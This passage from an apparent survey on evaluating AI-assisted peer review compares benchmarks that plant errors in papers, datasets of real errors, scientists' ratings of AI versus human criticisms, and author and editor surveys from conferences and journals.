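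Area chairs in the ICLR trial were not asked whether the revised reviews were more useful to them. NeurIPS includes that step in its 2026 experiment, where area chairs rate reviews without knowing whether the reviewer worked alone or with a language model.

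## Planting errors in papers and counting how many are caught

The experts behind ReviewCritique and *ReviewScore* had to read every paper to judge which criticisms were mistaken. A tester can avoid much of that work by putting a fault into a paper and checking whether a reviewer finds it. Liu and Shah did this by hand in 2023 with 13 short papers of their own. Language models now insert faults into hundreds of full-length papers, and the organisers of AAAI-26 used the method to test the system that reviewed the conference's submissions.

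### From a published paper to a faulty copy

The SPECS benchmark, from *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), follows a typical procedure. It is named after the five kinds of error it contains: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance.

1. Choose the papers. They took 120 papers accepted at AAAI's 2025 conference whose LaTeX source was public and compiled without errors.
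2. Insert a fault. GPT-5.4 received the source and a description of one kind of error, such as a missing baseline. It returned the lines to change, the new lines, and a reason why a reviewer should catch the error.
3. Check the edit. A script kept an edit only if the quoted lines matched the file and the new version compiled. This left 783 faulty copies with one planted error each.
4. Generate a review of each faulty copy.
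5. Have an LLM judge decide whether the review named the fault. The review had to identify that specific error, and the judge had to quote the passage that did so.

The judge's task is easier here than in most tests of AI reviews because it only has to decide whether a criticism describes a known error, not whether the criticism is right. Two people checked 40 of the judge's verdicts, and both agreed with 39 of them.

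Testers plant errors in accepted papers because these should have fewer errors of their own, and a reviewer gets no credit for finding those. They also prefer recent papers, so that the model can't spot an edit by comparing it with a memorised original.

### How the AAAI-26 system writes a review

The AAAI-26 system runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. It first converts each PDF into plain text with LaTeX notation for the equations, because in early trials the model misread formulas and tables when it had only the PDF. The model then gets both versions and works through five stages. At each stage, it also gets the results of the earlier ones.

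- Story: whether the paper addresses a real gap and its evidence supports the main contribution.
- Presentation: whether a researcher could follow the paper easily.
- Evaluations: the baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics. The model can run Python code.
- Correctness: the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python.
- Significance: how new the work is and which comparisons are missing. The model can search the web but has to ignore preprints.

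Next, the model drafts a review from all five sets of findings. It then checks its draft against the paper, flags unsupported claims, factual problems and unclear citations, and writes the final version. The review contains no score or recommendation.

A different model, o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for offensive or biased language, missing parts and anything that revealed the authors' identities. People inspected every review it flagged. This check could not detect false criticisms, because o4-mini wasn't given the papers. Biswas and colleagues also checked the 1,356 references in 100 of the reviews. All the cited works existed, but one reference named the wrong venue.

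The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day. Each cost under $1, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. Each review appeared, clearly labelled, next to at least two human ones.

### What the system caught

Biswas and colleagues compared three outputs on the 783 faulty copies: a review from a single prompt, the findings of the stage dedicated to that kind of error, and the full system's final review. In a separate audit, two people judged whether a reviewer should mention each of 35 planted errors. The last column gives the number that both thought a reviewer should mention.

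| Planted error | Number | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review | Worth mentioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

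The full system caught 500 errors and the single prompt 336. The improvement was largest for story errors, perhaps because a model writing a whole review at once does little to check whether the paper's argument holds together. Access to Python seems to have helped less than one might expect, since the correctness stage beat the single prompt by only eight points, which could be due to chance. The final review did better than the correctness stage, probably because other stages caught some of the same errors.

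The full system also does far more work than a single prompt, and nobody counted the false criticisms either one made. As in PaperWeakness, part of the gain may come from a longer list of complaints. A fairer test would compare the full system with several single-prompt reviews merged into one, and report the number of false criticisms for both.

Significance is the only category in which the final review did worse than the dedicated stage. The stage caught 82 of the 154 errors and the final review 69, so at least 13 errors were lost between the two. Biswas and colleagues confirm that the final reviews omitted some of the stage's findings, but they didn't test why. One possible reason is that the system has to condense five sets of findings into one review, which can turn a specific point about a missing comparison into a general remark about novelty that the judge would not accept. The self-critique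 may also have removed some points, because it checks the draft against the paper, and the evidence that a result isn't new is usually in other papers.

Or the system may have been right to drop some of them. The auditors agreed that only three of the seven significance errors they saw were worth mentioning. Across all five categories, they agreed that 22 of 35 errors (63%) were. A reviewer who named every serious planted error and ignored every trivial one would therefore score about 63%, almost exactly what the AAAI-26 system scored. The system surely caught some trivial errors and missed some serious ones, so its score doesn't show perfect judgement. But a score of 100% on SPECS would be a bad sign, because the reviewer would have named the trivial errors too. Such a test would be better if people first checked every planted error and recall were calculated only on those that matter.

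### How the choice of errors sets the score

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure but kept only errors that were hard to find. It started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's main claims and wrote an edit to undermine each claim. Fresh copies of the same model then removed the errors that looked too easy. In the last filter, the model received the edited paper and was told to find the error in it. *FLAWS* discarded every error the model found.

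Only 5% of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 passed the filters and left a paper that compiled. The final benchmark has 713 faulty copies of papers, each with one error. Gemini edited 448 of them and GPT-5 edited 265, and some papers appear in both sets. People checked a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 valid.

The models in this test list up to ten passages that may contain an error, with the most serious first, instead of writing a review. The table shows how often the planted error was in the first passage, the first three or the first ten.

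| Model | First passage | First three | First ten | Passages usually listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

GPT-5's 39.1% is far below the 76.4% of correctness errors that the AAAI-26 system caught with the same model. The system's extra stages may explain part of the gap, but the filters probably explain more. Neither figure estimates what share of the errors GPT-5 would find in an ordinary submission, because the tester decides how hard the errors are.

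The models' ranking also depends on how many passages they listed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner usually listed about twice as many as the others, and most of their lead disappears when only the first three count. An area chair who checks only three passages per paper would see little difference between the five models.

GPT-5's top choice was the planted error only 9% of the time, but its other top choices were not necessarily wrong. Published papers also contain real mistakes, as Bianchi and colleagues found, and *FLAWS* counts it as a miss when a model ranks one of these above the planted error. The same problem affects any test that scores only one known error per paper.

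Results also depend on luck, since a model that misses an error once may well find it on another try. The last filter had removed every error that GPT-5 found in its own edits, yet GPT-5 caught 30.9% of the remaining ones in the actual test, although the two searches weren't identical and the scoring was more lenient the second time.

### Missing experiments and contradictions

Planted errors also differ in the knowledge they require. LimitGen, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, mostly tests whether a reviewer notices missing elements or poor choices in a paper. GPT-4o edited 500 language-processing papers to produce 1,000 examples, for instance by removing an ablation study or a baseline, or replacing a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. People checked every example and revised 112.

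The reviewer is told which aspect of the paper to examine (methodology, experimental design, result analysis or literature review) and names up to three limitations. People found the planted limitation in 86.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 52.0%, and MARG, the system that divides a paper among several agents, in 68.1%. MARG ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that found the limitation in 49.1% of cases without the agents.

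Giving the models extracts from related papers raised GPT-4o's score to 64.2% and MARG's to 77.9%. This makes sense, because a reviewer has to know the standard baselines to notice that one is missing. It suggests that literature search is worth including in an agent, at least for catching this kind of fault. Weaker models gained only a few points from the same extracts.

These percentages are easy to inflate. LimitGen has eleven kinds of limitation, with at most four per aspect, and a reviewer gets three guesses at the right kind. In principle, a program that never read the paper could list the three most common limitations for each aspect and score at least 75%. LimitGen therefore also rates how closely the answer describes the planted limitation, from 0 to 5. People scored 3.52, MARG 1.83 and GPT-4o 1.34. The models trailed people by much more in describing the exact problem than in naming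 its type.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in papers and measured how serious each one was by its distance from a main claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each of 257 papers into a graph linking related claims, evidence, methods and other elements. A main claim is at distance 0, an element directly linked to it is at distance 1, and so on. The researchers then planted one contradiction at each distance, which produced 1,164 faulty copies.

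Teo and colleagues' own reviewing system reads the main text three times, first for an outline, then in detail, and finally to write the review. Using Claude Sonnet 4, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best system. The catch rate generally fell as the distance grew, as it should for a useful reviewer. Part of the lead came from the model, since an older single-prompt method improved considerably when they switched it to Claude.

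The 70% catch rate is the share of contradictions that at least one of four reviews identified. To get that rate, a user has to read all four reviews, including their false alarms.

A careful reader can find a planted contradiction without knowing the field, because the edit changes one passage while the rest of the paper still assumes the original. When authors make a real mistake, they usually don't know about it, and they write the abstract, experiments and conclusion to agree with it. The edits can also leave traces in the writing. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. *FLAWS* reduces the clash with the rest of the paper by letting the model edit several passages to keep the error consistent.

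### High recall and false alarms

Human reviewers also miss many planted errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into reports of randomised clinical trials. The reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

Current models seem to do much better on this kind of material. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a study in which language models beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical research, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 99%. Clinical trials follow fairly strict conventions on matters such as randomisation and blinding, so a reviewer can check a report against a known list of requirements. There is much less to check a machine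 learning paper against, so a score of 99% on trials is weak evidence of how well the same model would do there.

When recall gets that high, the number of false alarms becomes the more useful figure. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how recall can mislead. Suppose a model lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, and each reading has a 10% chance of including the one critical error. Ten readings will find the error about once on average, but somebody has to check about 100 objections to recognise it.

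Planted errors can't show whether the other 99 objections are valid, because the tester knows about only one fault. But the tester can easily add a control by running the reviewer on the original paper as well. If the reviewer makes the same objection there, it did not detect the planted error. Teo and colleagues ran a version of this control to test their LLM judge. On reviews of unedited papers, the judge correctly answered 99.9% of the time that the review had not named the contradiction, so generic complaints rarely earned credit. It recognised only 86.8% of the real catches, so the published scores are probably a little too low. The control would be especially useful for LimitGen, where a request for more baselines could apply equally well to the original paper.

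### Errors that the authors admitted

Real errors avoid the main weakness of planted ones, but they are hard to collect. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) started with withdrawn preprints and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that a reader could see in the paper. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. The most common types are faulty equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27).

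The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so it raised about 15 other objections for each listed error it found. It was also inconsistent. A typical single run caught 18.4% of the errors, while four runs together caught 37.8%.

SPOT counts every objection that isn't on its list as false, which seems harsh given how many mistakes Bianchi and colleagues found in published papers. Son and colleagues had experts check the unlisted objections to a few withdrawn papers, and only one was valid. It pointed out a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Many of the others were misreadings. In a chemistry paper, for example, o3 reported a conflict between two acid concentrations, but one was the acid's concentration before mixing and the other was its concentration in the final mixture. In a mathematics paper, both o3 and Gemini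 2.5 Pro criticised only the one section that the real error did not affect.

Jayaram and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model caught 16 of them (55.2%) in a single call and 26 (89.7%) as part of an agent system called the Paper Assistant Tool. In this system, one agent divides the paper by topic and decides how much computation each part needs. Other agents check the parts in depth with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses web search to catch invented references.

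Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but much of the difference does not come from better models. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, where o3 found nothing. On the 48 errors detectable from the text alone, o3's recall was about 35%. The newer test also accepts any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas SPOT requires the right location too. The gain from 16 to 26 is more convincing because both results come from the same model, papers and scoring rule, and a person checked every verdict. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim that the agent system disproved by constructing a counterexample.

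A model tested on withdrawn papers may already have read the retraction notice, in its training data or through a web search. Teo and colleagues switched off their system's literature search for this reason when they tested it on another set of withdrawn papers. The system raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26.1% of cases and matched the reason exactly in 16.1%, far below the 70% for planted contradictions of a main claim. The papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to match, such as one that only mentioned a flaw in Lemma 9. Even so, a catch rate on planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

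Jayaram and colleagues also estimate that a single model call on every new preprint before posting would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. This assumes that the authors would have recognised the right objection among the wrong ones, which the test did not count.

Trials with authors give some idea of that burden. Before the submission deadlines of ICML 2026 and STOC 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science, an earlier version of the tool reviewed more than 4,700 drafts. Of the authors who answered a survey, 35.4% at ICML and 11.6% at STOC said it had found a significant problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Only 64.8% and 55.8%, respectively, said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. These authors chose to use the tool and to answer the survey, so the figures may overstate its performance. But the errors were real, nobody had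 selected them for difficulty, and the person judging each objection knew the paper better than any outside expert. Such a trial can't measure recall, because nobody knows which errors the tool missed.

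## Having scientists score each criticism

Planting an error in a paper tests whether a reviewer finds that error, but nobody scores the rest of the review. In a study published in May 2026, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists score whole reviews. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They used the same scale for human and AI criticisms, so a criticism didn't count as right just because a human reviewer had made it.

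### The papers, the agents and the raters

The study needed papers whose reviews and pre-review manuscripts were both public, so that people and agents would judge the same text. Most of the papers (73) appeared in *Nature Communications*. They come from the physical, biological and health sciences, whereas most earlier tests of AI reviewers used papers about AI.

Three agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the papers. Each could open all of a paper's files, run commands and search the web. The search tool hid results from the publisher's sites, where an agent might have found the published version or its reviews. The prompt limited each review to five criticisms, with the most important first, and allowed the agent to return none. Its instructions were to leave out minor issues, quote evidence for every point and run the paper's code if possible. It also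 included a warning that experts would check the result. The agents wrote 4.2 criticisms per review on average, while the human reviewers, who had no limit, wrote 8.8.

About half of the raters were faculty members, and the rest were research scientists, postdocs and PhD students. They chose papers they felt qualified to judge. A second scientist independently rated 27 of the 82 papers.

### Three questions in a fixed order

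For each criticism, the scientist answered up to three questions.

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counts as a no, and the rating stops there.
2. Is it significant? A criticism is significant if it is insightful and would help to improve the paper, marginally significant if it is only worth keeping in the review (a typo, for example), and not significant if the review would be better without it. In the last case, the rating stops.
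3. Is there enough evidence or concrete reasoning to support it?

A criticism is good on all three counts if it is correct, fully significant and well supported. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a dataset called RevUtil, in which people rated 1,430 review points partly on whether the author could act on them. The scale used here has no separate mark for that.

On the papers with two raters, both gave the same answer to the first question for 85.8% of 908 criticisms. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because the raters answered "correct" 88.9% of the time on average. Both raters called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they disagreed on the other 129. Two raters who answered "correct" at random 88.9% of the time would agree on 80.3% of criticisms (0.889² + 0.111²). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the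 maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (85.8 − 80.3) ÷ (100 − 80.3) = 0.28.

Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82 here. It estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.889 × 0.111, or 19.7%. AC1 reflects how rarely a second expert would change a verdict. But the kappa matters more for identifying bad criticisms, because when one rater called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time.

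The raters agreed more about AI criticisms (kappa 0.47) than about human ones (0.12), perhaps because the agents had to quote the passages they relied on, which makes a misreading easier to confirm. The two raters agreed less on significance, choosing the same level only about 60% of the time.

### More mistakes, but a larger share of good criticisms

After rating a paper's criticisms, each scientist also named its best and worst human reviewer. The table gives averages over papers.

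| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Well supported | Good on all three counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three agents were wrong more often than the top-rated human. In the last column, all three beat the lowest-rated human, but only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant (11.6 points, 95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3).

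GPT-5.2 could make more mistakes and still have a larger share of good criticisms because most of the human's other points were correct but minor. Here are the ratings scaled to ten criticisms each. (They pool all the criticisms, so the shares differ slightly from the averages over papers.)

| Out of ten criticisms | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or unclear | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Correct but minor | 4.4 | 2.8 |
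| Correct and significant, but poorly supported | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Good on all three counts | 4.8 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.2 made 0.7 more incorrect points and 1.6 fewer minor ones. The instructions may explain much of the difference in minor points, since the agents were told to leave out minor issues and the human reviewers were not. Listing minor problems, such as unclear labels, lowers a reviewer's percentage here even when the list is helpful.

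The limit of five criticisms seems more likely to give the agents an advantage in these percentages, because it lets an agent drop its weakest points. Kim and colleagues instead describe the limit as a stricter standard for the agents. A fairer comparison would set the agents' lists against the five criticisms that each human reviewer considered most important.

A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good, but the top-rated human made more good criticisms per review, about 5.0 to GPT-5.2's 2.4. The raters also compared whole reviews and did not clearly favor GPT-5.2, judging its review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases.

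GPT-5.2's lead also depends on significance, the rating the scientists agreed on least. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, both judged only 30.5% of them good on all three counts. The agents' lower correctness is less surprising. The scientists' comments point to 16 recurring weaknesses, such as not knowing what a subfield considers normal, behind this and other problems.

### How much the reviewers repeat one another

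Two criticisms count as the same if they make the same complaint about the same target. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, those are different criticisms of the same target.

GPT-5.4 compared about 65,000 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the non-matching pairs. Real matches are so rare that even a few false ones distort the result, so Kim and colleagues estimated the true share of matches as (observed share − 0.032) ÷ (0.871 − 0.032). The correction lowers the share from 6.0% to 3.4% for two human reviewers and leaves it at about 21% for two different agents.

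The roughly sixfold difference is partly due to the length of the lists. If two people write nine criticisms each and share three, 3 of 81 pairs match, or 4%. If two agents write four each and share three, 3 of 16 pairs match, or 19%. A fairer comparison is the share of criticisms that at least one other member of a three-reviewer panel also made, which was about 76% for agents and 55% for people. These two figures don't seem to be corrected for false matches, which would inflate the human figure more because the human lists are longer. Still, agents clearly repeat one another more than people do, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper, reports a similar "hivemind effect" at ICLR 2026.

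The next table shows how many of a human reviewer's points the others also raised.

| Share of a human reviewer's points also raised by | Another human | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target | 43.8% | 64.2% | 83.0% |
| Same criticism | 25.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

One agent made about as many of the human's criticisms as a second human did, though its list was half as long. Three agents together commented on most of the things the human had criticized, but often made a different criticism. They did better on the human criticisms that the scientists had rated good on all three counts, making 59.2% of them.

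Criticisms that no human reviewer had raised made up 26% of the agents' total. The scientists rated 48.1% of these good on all three counts, almost exactly the top-rated human reviewer's average. For a paper on a wireless sensor, for example, one agent noticed that the released code limited sampling to about 2 measurements a second, although the paper claimed 800. Both scientists who scored this criticism rated it good on all three counts, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find it.

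The 26% may even be too low. Each AI criticism was compared with about 25 human ones. If GPT-5.4 wrongly matches 3.2% of pairs, it would match more than half of the truly new criticisms to at least one human criticism by mistake. The correction described above works for single pairs and may not fully remove this effect. The same problem would make the 46.3% too high.

Kim and colleagues also recombined the reviews of 53 papers into panels of three.

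| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Good on all three counts | Good and made by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one agent | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two agents | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three agents | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

They recommend two humans and one agent for organisers who want to keep today's amount of useful feedback, because this panel matches three humans in the last column and leaves less to read. But the last column excludes any good point that two reviewers make, even though the author still benefits from it, so it exaggerates what an author would lose with three agents.

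### Turning the ratings into an automatic test

Repeating 469 hours of rating for every new model is impractical, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench from 78 of the papers. They left out the other four because no human criticism of them was good on all three counts. An agent reviews each paper under the same rules as before. Its recall is the share of the good human criticisms that GPT-5.4 judges it to have also made. Its precision is the share of its own criticisms that an AI meta-reviewer, with access to the same files, considers good on all three counts.

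Each reference list contains between 1 and 36 human criticisms, with an average of ten. Officially, two scientists had to approve each criticism, but only 27 papers had a second rater, so most of the lists must rely on one scientist's judgement.

*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) points out that overlap with human reviews is hard to interpret because reviewers disagree so much, and it matches criticisms by category instead. PeerReview Bench keeps the individual criticisms but removes those the scientists considered poor. Low recall can still mean that the agent found other good points.

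| Model | Maximum allowed | Average written | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4.1 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 | 4.2 | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% |

These scores date from May 2026, so they don't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Among the models tested, newer ones did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 22.6%, about half that of Gemini 3.0 Pro, mainly because it made far fewer of the criticisms that humans made.

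An F1 of 50% is better than it sounds, because an agent that writes five criticisms can't cover ten reference criticisms unless some of its points match more than one. Even an excellent reviewer would therefore have a recall far below 100%. Allowing 15 criticisms moved GPT-5.4 from the bottom of the table to the top, so its score of 41.4% partly reflects how few criticisms it wrote. Testers should set the limit to suit the intended use before comparing models.

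The limit also matters when reading claims about products. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a web page about the public review tool that came out of this research, reports 95.5% precision and an average of 4.7 criticisms as if they described the same version of the tool. The version with 95.5% precision averaged 7.4 criticisms. The version that averaged 4.7 criticisms ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and had 71.5% precision.

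The precision scores are the weakest part of the benchmark, because the AI meta-reviewer is more generous than the scientists were.

| Share of criticisms good on all three counts | According to scientists | According to the AI meta-reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The two columns come from separate sets of reviews, and the second used a slightly newer version of the agent software. These differences could explain a few points, but are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2. The instructions are a more likely cause. The scientists had to reject a criticism if they had even a slight doubt about it, while the AI meta-reviewer was told to accept it if the core concern was valid. The AI was also told to use "marginally significant" only for typos and matters of style. Looser rules alone don't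 explain why the gap is so much smaller for Gemini 3.0 Pro, so even the order of the models by precision is uncertain.

The panel experiment is a more direct check because GPT-5.4 screened criticisms that scientists had already rated. It was a weak filter. From the panels of three agents, it removed about a third of the criticisms that fell short on at least one criterion, but also about a fifth of the good ones.

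GPT-5.4 was also unreliable at spotting incorrect criticisms. Where both scientists agreed, it caught 23 of the 36 incorrect criticisms (64%) but rejected 41 correct ones, so only 36% of its rejections were right. AI reviewers had written 10 of the 13 incorrect criticisms it accepted. One of those 10 said that a statistical method was mathematically impossible, although the paper's method dealt with the problem it raised. GPT-5.4 rejected the criticism about the wireless sensor on the grounds that the released code might not be the code used in the experiments.

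### Published papers and visible authorship

All 82 papers eventually appeared in a *Nature*-family journal. The agents read the pre-review manuscripts, which still had faults to find. But the sample contains no papers that these journals rejected, so it can't show how an agent handles a hopeless submission, or whether its criticisms would help an editor tell such a paper from a good one.

A reviewer can make several defensible criticisms and still miss the flaw that should decide the outcome, and scoring those criticisms would not reveal the omission. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection, and the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Many of the criticisms may have been valid,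 since published papers have faults too. But when Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws.

Some of the human reviews may have been in the models' training data, since the papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025 and their reviews are public. Training on those reviews would inflate the agents' overlap with the human reviewers, and blocking the publisher's websites doesn't prevent this.

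The scientists could also tell which criticisms came from AI. The rating form used labels such as "AI Reviewer 1", and the agents' criticisms each had a claim followed by quotations and comments, while each human criticism was a single paragraph. This could have affected the ratings in either direction. Some scientists wrote that they were impressed to see a reviewer check the code, which may have made them more generous. Others may have looked harder for mistakes because they distrusted AI.

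Some criticisms were also difficult for the scientists to check. One scientist asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a criticism of the code was right instead of reading the code, and another accepted several criticisms as reasonable but admitted they weren't an expert in the analysis. Errors in rating criticisms based on code matter because these criticisms are among the most useful an agent can add to a human review. Anyone repeating the study could put all the criticisms into the same format, hide who wrote them, and ask the raters to mark which claims they had checked themselves.

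## Comparing whole reviews by people and by AI

In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 had the largest share of good criticisms, but the scientists did not clearly prefer its reviews as a whole. Several studies from 2026 compare whole reviews directly. Their results range from a preference for the human reviews to a preference for the AI review in nearly every pair, and depend heavily on whether authors, editors or a language model did the judging.

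### Authors and reviewers at AAAI-26

The largest comparison comes from AAAI-26, where a system built on GPT-5 reviewed every paper alongside at least two people. Biswas and colleagues offered authors and committee members a questionnaire about each review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the differences between the average ratings of AI and human reviews, with positive numbers favouring the AI reviews.

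| Criterion | Difference |
|---|---|
| Finds technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests ways to improve the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests ways to improve the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

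The AI reviews also led on a ninth criterion, by a smaller margin. Respondents thought the AI reviews found more technical errors in the papers but also contained more errors of their own, which is plausible for a reviewer that makes more technical claims.

When asked about the AI reviews alone, 53.9% of respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it had raised important points that the human reviews left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

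Respondents also left 320 usable written comments. Their most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. In the planted-error test, the system had also caught significance errors least often.

These ratings come from people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews were written by AI. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so at most 2.5% of the 22,977 papers have an author's rating of the AI review. The AI reviews also gave no score or recommendation, so an author with low scores could blame only the human reviewers. Resentment over rejection can't fully explain the ratings, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

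The averages also combine different groups of people. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly than committee members do, their larger share of the responses would by itself lower the human average. That share can't explain the whole gap either, because the gap was larger among authors than among committee members.

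### Authors who preferred the human reviews

Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, got nearly the opposite result in the life sciences. They contacted 408 authors whose preprints had gone through Review Commons, a service that reviews papers without accepting or rejecting them. The authors could compare their human reviews with a report from an AI tool called qed. The 109 who gave ratings found the human reviews more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based, and rated the two about equally on clarity and politeness.

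These authors also knew which report came from AI. But they compared one AI report with the human reviewers' combined comments, typically from three people, whereas respondents at AAAI-26 rated each review separately. Human reviewers mostly raise different issues, so three together cover far more than one. An AI review could easily be better than a typical human review and worse than three combined, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

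The tools were also very different. qed breaks a paper into a tree of claims and lists the gaps in the support for each one, so its output doesn't look like an ordinary review. Two of the study's three authors founded qed and the third manages Review Commons, so the team had some reason to favour each side.

Lemberger and colleagues also asked authors how they would like to use AI reviews. By far the most popular answer was to check their own manuscripts before submission, followed by helping reviewers cross-check their reports. Few wanted a journal that relied on AI reviews, even with an editor overseeing them.

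### Editors who did not know which review was which

*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected. People had written 77 of the reviews, and Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote another 41. Two investigators put all 118 into the same template and removed bullet points, formulaic openings and other typical signs of AI writing, so that knowing the source of a review would not bias its score. Two experienced editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 in seven areas.

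The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews were significantly better in five areas, but their table shows a sixth, understanding of the manuscript. Only politeness showed no clear difference. The AI average is so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly separate a good AI review from an excellent one. The researchers also didn't assess how well the two editors agreed with each other.

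Zancanaro and colleagues deliberately used whatever human reviews the journal had received, including weak ones, because editors have to work with such reviews in practice. The majority recommendation of a paper's human reviewers matched the journal's decision in 71.9% of cases, and the AI's recommendation matched it in 67.5%. The journal had the human reviews when it decided, so this close result is more favourable to the AI than it looks.

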